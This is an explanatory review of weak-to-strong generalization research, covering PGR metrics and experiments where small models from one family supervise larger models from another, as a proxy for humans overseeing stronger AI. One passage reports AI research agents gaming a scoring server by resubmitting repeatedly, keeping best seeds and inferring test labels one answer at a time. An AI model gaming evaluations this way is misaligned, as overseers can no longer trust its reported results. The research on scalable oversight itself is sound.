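# Weak-to-strong experiments with supervisors and students from different model families

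## What does a weak-to-strong experiment measure, and why pair different families?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large language model learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less capable model and ends up better at the task than the smaller model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around this effect at OpenAI as a stand-in for a problem that was hard to study directly. Developers shape AI models partly through people's judgements of their output, which works while people can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, people mostly can't, and the human supervisor is then less capable than the model. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, explains that a small model represents the human and a large one represents the system that humans can no longer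 check.

In the original experiments, the small and large models were closely related. Other groups have since paired models from different developers, such as a Qwen model from Alibaba supervising a Llama model from Meta. These pairings raise the question of whether a student gains more from a supervisor unlike itself. The answer depends partly on which of two quantities researchers use to measure the gain.

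### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment needs a task with known correct answers and two pretrained models, which have so far only learned to predict text. Burns and colleagues split the task's examples in half. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further) on the correct labels for one half. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled the other half. On yes-or-no tasks, these weak labels were probabilities, such as an 80% chance of "yes". They then fine-tuned the large model, the strong student, on only the weak labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its training labels are correct. All the models are scored on a separate test set with correct answers.

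A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would copy the mistakes too and score no better than the supervisor. Researchers hoped that the student, a larger model, had already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, so the weak labels would only have to show it which task to do. They call this elicitation, which means bringing out knowledge the student already has rather than teaching it something new.

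Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the trained student 76% and the ceiling 82%. The student has made up 6 points of the 12-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as it would have with perfect labels, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that ran the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly gets a PGR of exactly 0. To score above 0, the student must therefore make some errors in predicting the supervisor's labels, even though its training rewards predicting them correctly.

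The ratio is also meaningful only when there is a gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1. Because the gap depends on both the supervisor and the student, two students can improve on the supervisor by the same number of points and get different PGRs if their ceilings differ.

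PGR leaves out how well the large model did before any weak supervision. Suppose that in the example it started at 65%. The gain over the initial student is then 11 points, although the student beat its supervisor by only 6. A little algebra connects the two quantities:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{weak supervisor} - \text{initial student}) + \text{PGR} \times (\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor})$$

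With the numbers above, the gain is 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 points. The 5 points are the supervisor's head start over the large model. A weak supervisor can be ahead at this stage because it has already trained on correct labels for the task and the large model has not. If the large model had started at 75%, the gain would shrink to 1 point and the PGR would still be 0.5. If instead the supervisor had scored 74%, with the other scores unchanged, the PGR would drop to 0.25 and the gain would still be 11 points.

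The choice of baseline matters because Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure gains from the initial student. Their paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether gains rise as supervisor and student become less similar. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students started at 75.1%. The supervisors were 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 and the ceilings 11.2. The supervisors' head start therefore makes up more than half of the 7.4-point gain, while the PGR from the same averages is about 0.46.

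The two measures can disagree about whether the training helped. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. Such a student may still have outperformed its supervisor, even though training made it worse.

### One lineage, and what counts as another

All the language models in the 2023 experiments belonged to one series. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset, and their pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The common phrase "GPT-2-level supervisor" describes a level of ability. The series did not include GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

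GPT-4 students with GPT-2-level supervisors typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, while students learning to predict which chatbot replies people prefer recovered roughly 10%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%.

A model family here means the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Google's Gemma 2. They usually have overlapping training data and the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads and predicts. Lineage is what two models share by descent, which can be starting weights, pretraining data, or distillation from a common model (training one model on another's outputs). Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a similar idea of lineage and look for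 traces of it in model weights. They distinguish models with independent origins, models of one series (which share an architecture and a training pipeline but differ in size), and models derived from a single pretrained base. They offer these as reference points and expect real pairs to fall in between.

The supervisor and student in a weak-to-strong experiment can come from the same family or from different developers. OpenAI's series is a clear example of one family, and EleutherAI's pair is about as clear an example of different developers. EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many.

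In a less obvious case, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same brand but a different generation. With this pair, AI agents running their own experiments found a training method that reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. When the team tried another of the agents' better methods on a production-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was within the noise. Wen and colleagues remark that such methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from any single pair.

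A pair like Qwen1.5 and Qwen3 could count as one family or two, and *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives a rough way to decide. It compares 32 open models on 250 factual prompts by measuring how far any two overlap in their top 20 candidates for the next token. The average overlap was 0.38 for models of different sizes from one group, 0.37 for successive generations from one developer, and 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. Part of the overlap comes from shared vocabulary, and correcting for that lowers the figures to 0.28, 0.25 and 0.17. By this measure, successive generations are almost as similar as different sizes from one group, so they should not be grouped with cross-developer pairs. Qwen1.5 and Qwen3 are more than one generation apart, though, so they may well overlap by less than 0.37.

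Models with different names can also be closely related. DeepSeek released several models under its R1 name that it had built on Qwen and Llama checkpoints, so an "R1" model supervising a Qwen model may be directly descended from Qwen. Among the kinds of relationship that Wu and colleagues compare across their 32 models, the highest average overlap, 0.48, is between Pythia models that trained on identical data but share no weights, although that average comes from only three pairs. Distillation also means that some small models have already learned from a larger one before anyone uses them as weak supervisors. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling, and Google trained Gemma-2 2B and 9B on the predictions of a larger teacher.

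### Why the pairing matters

A supervisor's family can matter because a student's accuracy depends on which errors the supervisor makes, as well as how many. Burns and colleagues reported evidence of this in their first paper. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any mistake a supervisor made. It barely improved on its supervisors. The experimenters then replaced the weak labels with correct labels, flipping some at random to keep the number of errors the same. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the student was far more accurate than its labels.

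Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for linear students and squared error. In the simplest case, the student can represent only some patterns in the data, and training keeps whatever part of the labels fits those patterns and discards the rest. Write *e* for the supervisor's error and split it into a part *e*₁ that the student can represent and a part *e*₂ that it cannot. Then

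$$\text{supervisor's risk} = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = A + \|e_1\|^2,$$

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits *e*₁ in full and filters out *e*₂. In one of Li and Cai's examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations. The student ends up with a risk of 3 if their largest errors fall outside what it can represent, and with a risk of 6 if they fall inside. The proof does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, which is not linear, and it makes no mention of families. But it is at least plausible that a small model's mistakes are easier to represent for a larger sibling with the same pretraining data than for a model with a different history. If so, experiments within one family sample only one kind of supervisor, and perhaps an unfavourable one.

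The weak supervisor stands in for a human, who shares neither weights nor a pretraining run with a language model. In that respect, a Qwen model supervising a Llama model resembles the human case more closely than one GPT-4-series model supervising another. The resemblance is limited, though, because the language model learned from a great deal of human text.

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup differs from humans supervising future models, both of which arise because models learn from human text. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, so a model under human supervision could easily learn to give the answers its supervisors would give. The students in the experiments weren't familiar with small language models in this way, and larger students reproduced their supervisors'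 errors less often than smaller ones did. To test what happens when imitation is easy, the team added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as what "I think" the answer is. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

Pairing different families addresses only part of this problem. It removes shared family as a reason the student might easily copy the supervisor's errors, and it lets researchers vary the kind of error while keeping the student fixed. But the student still hasn't spent its pretraining learning to predict its supervisor. Llama has had far less training on Qwen's mistakes than a future model would have on ours. In this respect, a cross-family pair may resemble the human case even less than a same-family pair does. If supervisors from other families turn out to teach more because their errors are hard to copy, human supervisors might not have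 the same advantage.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data contains examples of people doing the tasks the experiment tests, or close variants. Simple science questions, for example, almost certainly appear there with their answers. This may make the student's knowledge artificially easy to elicit. Superhuman abilities could be harder to elicit because the pretraining data might contain no examples of them, since nobody would have written any.

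Changing the supervisor's family doesn't fix this, because the leak comes from the student's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues avoided it by using image models instead of language models. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO models, which learn from unlabelled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The larger DINO student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 0.42. AlexNet and DINO are unrelated, so this is also a cross-lineage pair, but the leakage disappeared because DINO's pretraining used no labels. Llama 3, by contrast, had been pretrained on the same sort of human question-and-answer text as any other large language model before Qwen labelled any examples for it.

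## What happens when a weak model labels examples for a student of another family?

In the simplest weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor gives the student only its answer to each question, either as a class label such as "correct" or as a probability for each class. In the code that Burns and colleagues released with their paper, each model processes the question with its own tokenizer and outputs a probability for each class. A Llama student can therefore train on a Qwen model's labels or probabilities even though the two models split text into different tokens.

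A fair comparison is harder to find because a student from another family is often also larger, newer or better at the task than the same-family student it is compared with, and some experiments have no same-family student at all.

### One pair on 25 datasets

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 classification datasets. Burns and colleagues had used 22 of them. EleutherAI added two others and included a second version of one of the 22, so that its science questions appeared both with and without a supporting passage.

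Both models trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The student learned from Qwen's probabilities, and by default its training included OpenAI's extra term rewarding confidence. The team decided when to stop training by checking how well the student predicted Qwen's labels on a separate validation set, without using the correct answers. They scored every model by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

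The PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. This is good evidence that a student can outperform a supervisor from another developer across a wide range of language tasks. The experiments don't show whether Llama 3 would have improved more with a small Llama as its supervisor than it did with Qwen, because EleutherAI didn't run that control.

The team also tried to improve on the basic training method, mostly without success. In one attempt, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. Training only on examples where the student was unsure, or penalizing the student for spreading its probability across both answers, was not convincingly better than ordinary training either.

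EleutherAI also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict Qwen's labels from Llama's activations. The team hoped the probes would pick up the task, which Llama already represents well, and miss Qwen's quirks. They tried using the probes' predictions directly, replacing Qwen's labels with them, and discarding the labels that a probe disagreed with most. All three did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the ordinary student.

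Only the confidence term showed some promise. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (paired t-test, p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that OpenAI's results show little benefit from this term for models of roughly these sizes. The team concludes that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of Llama's knowledge of these tasks. That conclusion depends on which alternatives they tried, and later work on another pair of models found methods that greatly improved PGR.

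### One supervisor, three students

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They used Llama2-7B to supervise a larger model from its own family, Llama2-13B, and two models from outside it, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They trained all three students with LoRA for three epochs at the same learning rate.

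Three of the four tasks are multiple choice. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, and the commonsense part of ETHICS involves judging whether someone's behavior was acceptable. For these tasks, the supervisor gives the student only the answer it chose, without probabilities. For the fourth task, GSM8K, the supervisor writes its own answers to grade-school math problems.

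The table gives accuracy in percent after plain training on the supervisor's answers, followed by the student's ceiling.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B (supervisor) | 80.1 | 40.4 | 79.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama2-13B (student / ceiling) | 81.2 / 85.5 | 44.4 / 50.9 | 67.2 / 84.2 | 6.2 / 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B (student / ceiling) | 84.2 / 90.2 | 50.9 / 59.4 | 73.4 / 89.8 | 5.9 / 12.6 |
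| Llama3-8B (student / ceiling) | 78.6 / 89.1 | 44.8 / 60.9 | 60.5 / 86.5 | 7.1 / 12.6 |

Mistral did best on all three multiple-choice tasks. Its PGR was 0.40 on HellaSwag and 0.55 on MMLU, compared with 0.21 and 0.39 for Llama2-13B. Llama3-8B did worst, with −0.17 and 0.22. On ETHICS, all three students scored below their supervisor, with Mistral the closest to it. The GSM8K scores are so low that the PGR figures are hard to interpret. Llama2-13B's PGR of 0.24 there comes from an improvement of 0.4 percentage points.

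If Llama 3 counts as a separate family from Llama 2, these results are mixed, since Mistral beat the same-family student and Llama 3 lost to it. But Llama 3 is Meta's successor to Llama 2, and the token-overlap figures from Wu, Zhao and Chen suggest that successive generations are nearly as alike as different sizes within one group. If so, Mistral is the only student from another family, and its lead is what one would expect if students learn more from supervisors unlike themselves.

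Mistral is also a better model than Llama2-13B. When trained on correct labels, it scores 5 to 9 points higher on the multiple-choice tasks, so it might well learn more from the same weak labels regardless of its family. PGR corrects for some of this by dividing by the size of the gap, but a more capable student won't necessarily recover the same fraction of a larger gap.

Llama3-8B is a closer match for Mistral in ability. Their ceilings are within 1.5 points of each other on HellaSwag and MMLU, yet Mistral finished about 6 points ahead on both. This gap is not clear evidence of an effect of family, because Llama3-8B also did poorly when Guo and Yang had Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, supervise it. On ETHICS, Mistral scored 89.4% and its student 66.9%. On HellaSwag, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the student 86.6%. PGR has no meaning in either case, because the supervisor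 scored above the student's ceiling. It was 0.31 on MMLU and −2.43 on GSM8K, where the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling were only a point apart.

Llama3-8B seems to have performed poorly when trained on imperfect labels in this setup, whether the labels came from a model in its own family or another. The shared learning rate may have suited it less well than it suited the other students. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much they would change if someone repeated the training.

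The ranking of the students depends on the training method. Guo and Yang mainly propose filtering the labels. They ask the supervisor each question several times, with the answer options reordered (or, for math problems, the question reworded), and keep the half of the questions on which its answers vary least. Using several versions of each question also produces more training data. With all of that data, Llama3-8B moved from last place to first on HellaSwag, with a PGR of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama2-13B.

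On MMLU, the same method gave 0.91 for Llama2-13B, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.35 for Llama3-8B. When Guo and Yang cut the filtered data back to the original size, Mistral led on MMLU again, with 0.56 to Llama2-13B's 0.40 and Llama3-8B's 0.33. The first three results are therefore not enough to conclude that students learn best from their own family.

The vision experiment by Burns and colleagues also has one supervisor and more than one student. AlexNet labeled images for two DINO models, a larger vision transformer and a smaller ResNet-50, and the team trained only a linear classifier on each student's frozen features, using 40,000 images. The ResNet-50 beat AlexNet by 4.1 points, about half the vision transformer's margin, but its PGR was higher, 0.58 against 0.42, because its ceiling was much lower, at 63.7%. Two students that share no lineage with their supervisor can thus differ in PGR by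 0.16, about the same as the difference between Mistral and Llama2-13B on MMLU.

### One student, two supervisors

The opposite design keeps the student fixed and varies the supervisor. OpenAI's released code makes this easy to run. It supports four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of first-generation Qwen, the latter from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The user supplies a list of models, and the program trains each one on labels from itself and from every earlier model in the list. A list with both families produces same-family pairs, such as Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, and cross-family pairs, such as GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B.

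The code's plotting script lists the models in order of size, with the GPT-2 models before the Qwen models. A sweep in that order gives every cross-family pair a GPT-2 supervisor and a larger Qwen student. The script takes the median PGR over all pairs without separating them by family. Burns and colleagues warn that the code is not well tested and that its settings differ from those in their paper, although in their experience it gives similar results when the size gaps are large.

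In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used this code to train Qwen-14B under both kinds of supervisor. The student learned from the supervisor's probabilities on up to 20,000 examples per task. The tasks were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a passage).

With plain training, the supervisor's family made almost no difference to PGR on two of the three tasks. On SciQ, PGR was 0.46 with GPT-2 and 0.45 with Qwen-1.8B, and on CosmosQA it was 0.21 with both. On BoolQ, PGR was higher with the same-family supervisor (0.18) than with the one from another family (0.04).

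However, GPT-2 is a much worse supervisor than Qwen-1.8B. It scored 64.7% on SciQ, compared with 83.8% for Qwen-1.8B, and was 12 to 14 points behind on the other two tasks. The equal PGRs could mean that family doesn't matter, or that an advantage from being unlike the student made up for GPT-2's worse labels. These experiments can't show which explanation is right.

Here too, which supervisor looks better depends on the measure. On SciQ, the student trained on GPT-2's labels beat its supervisor by 13.2 points, while the one trained on Qwen-1.8B's labels beat its supervisor by only 4.3. But GPT-2's student reached 77.9% accuracy and Qwen-1.8B's reached 88.1%. On all three tasks, the same-family supervisor produced the more accurate student.

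Lang and colleagues also found that the same change to the training method can help with one supervisor and hurt with another. On BoolQ, adding OpenAI's confidence term raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33 under Qwen-1.8B but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 under GPT-2. The term trains the student partly toward its own current answers. One plausible reason is that about a third of GPT-2's labels were wrong, so the student had worse answers to become confident in.

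The paper's own method first estimates which questions the student can already answer. It then uses the student's answers as labels for those questions and the supervisor's smoothed labels for the rest. This gave the highest PGR with both supervisors on all three tasks, but the method needs correct labels from another dataset to learn which questions the student can answer.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used small GPT-2 models to supervise larger GPT-2 models and two OPT models from Meta. The students learned to judge which of two replies was more harmless by training on the supervisor's probabilities. In most cases they outperformed their supervisors. But both OPT students were larger than any of the GPT-2 students, so size could equally explain any difference between the families. Yang and colleagues later added Mistral-7B as a student, but in those runs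 the supervisor labeled replies as preferred or rejected instead of providing probabilities.

### One pair, many methods

Wen and colleagues used the same Qwen1.5 supervisor and Qwen3 student throughout and varied almost everything else. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The team tested the students on held-out examples from the two training datasets and on two other preference benchmarks.

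Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. These included training on all the weak labels, training only on those the supervisor was confident about, and training the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They could read each other's findings and reuse each other's code.

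The pair never changed, so the whole 0.74 improvement in PGR, from 0.23 by hand to 0.97 by the agents, came from the method. In Guo and Yang's experiment, the best and worst students under plain training were 0.34 apart on MMLU and 0.57 apart on HellaSwag. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a researcher who changed both the training method and the pair could easily mistake one effect for the other.

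One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student on the half of the examples that the supervisor was most confident about, then on the full set at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another method, which reached 0.93, relied much more on the student. It searched the student's internal activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separated true from false. It then used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of that direction meant "true", and gave more weight in training to examples where the direction and the labels agreed. When so much of the information comes from the student, the supervisor's family probably matters less.

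The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into something closer to a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best-scoring run. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

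Tasks that the agents had not been optimizing for are a better test of the methods. With the same two models, the best method reached 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code. Anthropic describes the code result as still double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much weaker for code than for math.

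Changing the models as well was less successful. One method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the untrained student's own preference between the two replies. It reached 0.78 on chat preferences with the Qwen pair but brought no clear improvement at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, where the best configuration raised the score by only half a point. The student's preferences on the production data were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't elicit those preferences well enough, because they only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token.

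A method that works very well for one pair of models may do little for another, and the ranking of pairs may change with the method. A convincing test of whether family matters would need to use the same method throughout and match the models' abilities. It would also help to measure how similar the two models in each pair are, as Goel and colleagues did for their 12 pairs, instead of relying on the developers' names.

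The table lists each supervisor-student pair and its PGR, with plain training unless noted. Any same-family control differs from its cross-family pair in size or ability as well as in family.

| Source | Supervisor → student | Tasks | PGR | Same-family control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5-0.5B → Llama 3 8B | 21 classification datasets | Above 0 on all 21 (with confidence term) | No |
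| Guo and Yang | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | HellaSwag; MMLU; ETHICS; GSM8K | 0.21; 0.39; −2.25; 0.24 | This is the control |
| Guo and Yang | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | Same four | 0.40; 0.55; −0.52; 0.01 | Yes, with a less capable student |
| Guo and Yang | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B (next generation) | Same four | −0.17; 0.22; −2.44; 0.19 | Yes, with a less capable student |
| Guo and Yang | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | Same four | Undefined; 0.31; undefined; −2.43 | No |
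| Lang and colleagues | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | SciQ; BoolQ; CosmosQA | 0.45; 0.18; 0.21 | This is the control |
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | Same three | 0.46; 0.04; 0.21 | Yes, with a more accurate supervisor |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 models → OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B | Harmlessness judgments | Not given; accuracies in charts | Yes, with smaller students |
| Burns and colleagues | AlexNet → DINO ResNet-50; DINO ViT-B/8 | ImageNet | 0.58; 0.42 | No |
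| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat → Qwen3-4B-Base (same brand) | Chat preferences | 0.23 (best hand-tuned method); 0.97 (agents' best) | No |

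## What changes when the supervisor supplies preferences, text or token probabilities?

A class label gives the student an answer but not how the supervisor reached it. In other experiments, the supervisor instead supplies a preference between two replies, a written solution, or a probability for every possible next token. Preferences and text are as easy to use as class labels when the models come from different developers. Token probabilities are harder to use because models from different families usually have different vocabularies.

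### Preferences between two replies

Chatbot developers often collect preferences by showing people a prompt with two replies and asking which is better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) had small models do most of the judging. Their students learned to write better replies, whereas Wen and colleagues' students only predicted which reply people would prefer.

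The supervisors were Meta's OPT-125M and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each learned to score replies using human preferences from 30% of the data, then labeled the other 70% by choosing the higher-scoring reply. The student first learned to imitate the chosen replies, then trained with direct preference optimization, which makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

The paper's own method also weights each example by the supervisor's confidence:

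$$C = 2\,(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5)$$

Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. An example gets a weight of 0.8 if the supervisor is 90% sure and 0 if it is 50% sure.

The results are in gold reward accuracy, the percentage of prompts on which the student's reply after preference optimization scores higher than its reply before. A separate model, trained to score replies, does the scoring. An accuracy of 50% means no overall improvement. Unlike PGR, the measure has no performance ceiling as a reference point, and a student that was already good has less room to improve.

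The table shows the three cross-family pairs. "Harmless" and "Helpful" are two parts of a preference dataset from Anthropic.

| Supervisor → student | Data | Plain weak labels | Weighted weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → Qwen-2.5-14B | Harmless | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.3 |
| | Helpful | 55.9 | 57.2 | 54.1 |
| | Both | 77.7 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B → OPT-13B | Harmless | 72.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
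| | Helpful | 75.4 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| | Both | 57.2 | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmless | 61.9 | 63.1 | 60.6 |
| | Helpful | 60.1 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| | Both | 67.2 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Average | | 66.0 | 68.2 | 65.0 |

Small models from another family were at least as useful as human labels here. The weighting may not account for all of the extra 2.2 points, because the plain method, from earlier work by Tao and Li, also trains the supervisor differently. On the combined data, supervisors trained that way agreed with people only about 52% of the time, compared with 63% or 64% for the supervisors in the weighted method. Oddly, these labels worked as well as human ones despite being barely better than chance. Gold reward accuracy may not be very sensitive to label quality.

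Afzali and colleagues ran same-family pairs with two of these students, so on the combined data each of the two has one supervisor from its own family and one from the other. Each cell lists the result with plain labels first, then the weighted result.

| Student | OPT-125M supervisor | Qwen2.5-0.5B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 56.7 / 61.3 | 57.2 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 80.6 |

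OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B both did better with the Qwen supervisor, which is four times the size of the OPT one, so OPT-13B learned better from the supervisor from the other family. Each supervisor and each student appears once in a same-family pair and once in a cross-family pair, so averaging each kind of pair cancels out any general advantage of one model over another. On average, same-family pairs scored 1.6 points higher with plain labels and about 0.2 points lower with weighted ones. These are single runs, and the same-family scores had standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points across different thirds of the test set. This small but balanced comparison shows no sign that family matters for preferences.

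### Written answers and reasoning

A student trained on the supervisor's written answers learns to predict them. It can pick up the supervisor's style, reasoning and mistakes, and possibly traits that no reader would notice in the text.

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) designed a task that separates style from accuracy. They had small Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models answer questions in the voice of a pirate, then trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the answers. GPT-4o graded the content and style of the students' answers separately, each from 1 to 10.

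The small models were better at pirate dialect than at facts. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in dialect that it was John Wayne, when it was Paul Newman. Students that trained directly on such answers learned to talk like pirates, but their content scores fell well below their starting level, and fell further when the supervisor was less accurate.

To avoid this, Somerstep and colleagues put some of the weak answers in the student's prompt as examples, had the student answer the remaining questions, and trained it on its own answers. With the examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the dialect and named Paul Newman. With Llama 2 as supervisor, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When Llama 2 instead trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini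 scored 8.4 for style but only 3.8 for content.

Somerstep and colleagues also tried math problems. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it considerably worse than before training. Training it on its own rewritten solutions made it better, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from that method. They argue that weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to improve on its performance before this training, as well as a positive PGR. All of their students come from OpenAI and none of their supervisors do, so the experiments can't show whether a same-family supervisor would have harmed the students less.

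*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) uses math solutions written by small Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models to supervise Llama2-70B. This allows a comparison between model families, since the student model stays the same and one of the three supervisors is from its own family. But the supervisors' accuracy on grade-school math differs by tens of percentage points, so a difference between the resulting students could easily come from the supervisors' ability rather than their family.

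When the supervisor writes out its reasoning, experiments need to match more than accuracy. In Yuan, Xiao and colleagues' *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2026), the supervisors had learned to write long, structured solutions through reinforcement learning on math. The main experiments use only Qwen2.5 models as supervisors and students, so they include no cross-family pairs. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially averaged 30.7% on five reasoning benchmarks, and its 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor averaged 30.9%. After training on the supervisor's solutions, the student averaged 45.6%.

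Using only the solutions with correct final answers raised this to 50.8%, slightly above the 49.3% that the student reached through its own reinforcement learning. Even the solutions with wrong final answers brought it to 43.8%, so the student must have learned a good deal from how the solutions were written, whether or not they were right. The student of a 32-billion-parameter supervisor without the reasoning training scored 67.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.2% for the student of the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. If supervisors from two families differ in how much reasoning they write out, that difference could easily hide any effect of family.

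*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) includes one cross-family pair, in which Google's Gemma 3-1B supervises Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on math. Llama writes its own solutions instead of imitating Gemma's reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the same final answer as Gemma.

Many of Gemma's answers are wrong, so the method filters them with a trust function, a small neural network that uses Gemma's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. It is trained on GSM8K, an easier set of math problems with known answers. From Gemma's answers to about 7,500 MATH training problems, the filter then picks the 500 it rates most likely to be correct. About 95% of these are correct.

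Gemma scored 43.5% on the test problems and the untrained Llama student scored 45.8%. Training on 500 unfiltered answers lowered the student's score to 43.0%. With the filter, the student reached 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it got from training on correct labels. The paper reports a recovery of 92.2%, which is the PGR as Burns and colleagues define it. The paper's own formula uses the untrained student's score as the baseline instead of the supervisor's, and gives 89.3%.

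All the other pairs in the paper come from a single family, and on competition math they did well even without the filter. Qwen3-8B rose from 18.9% to 26.0% when supervised by Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 4.3% of the test problems. Students may cope better with unfiltered answers from their own family, but the tests also differ, and the contrast may be due to the students rather than to how they were paired. Qwen models can improve at math under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with being correct, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose a Llama student to rule out this explanation for their results.

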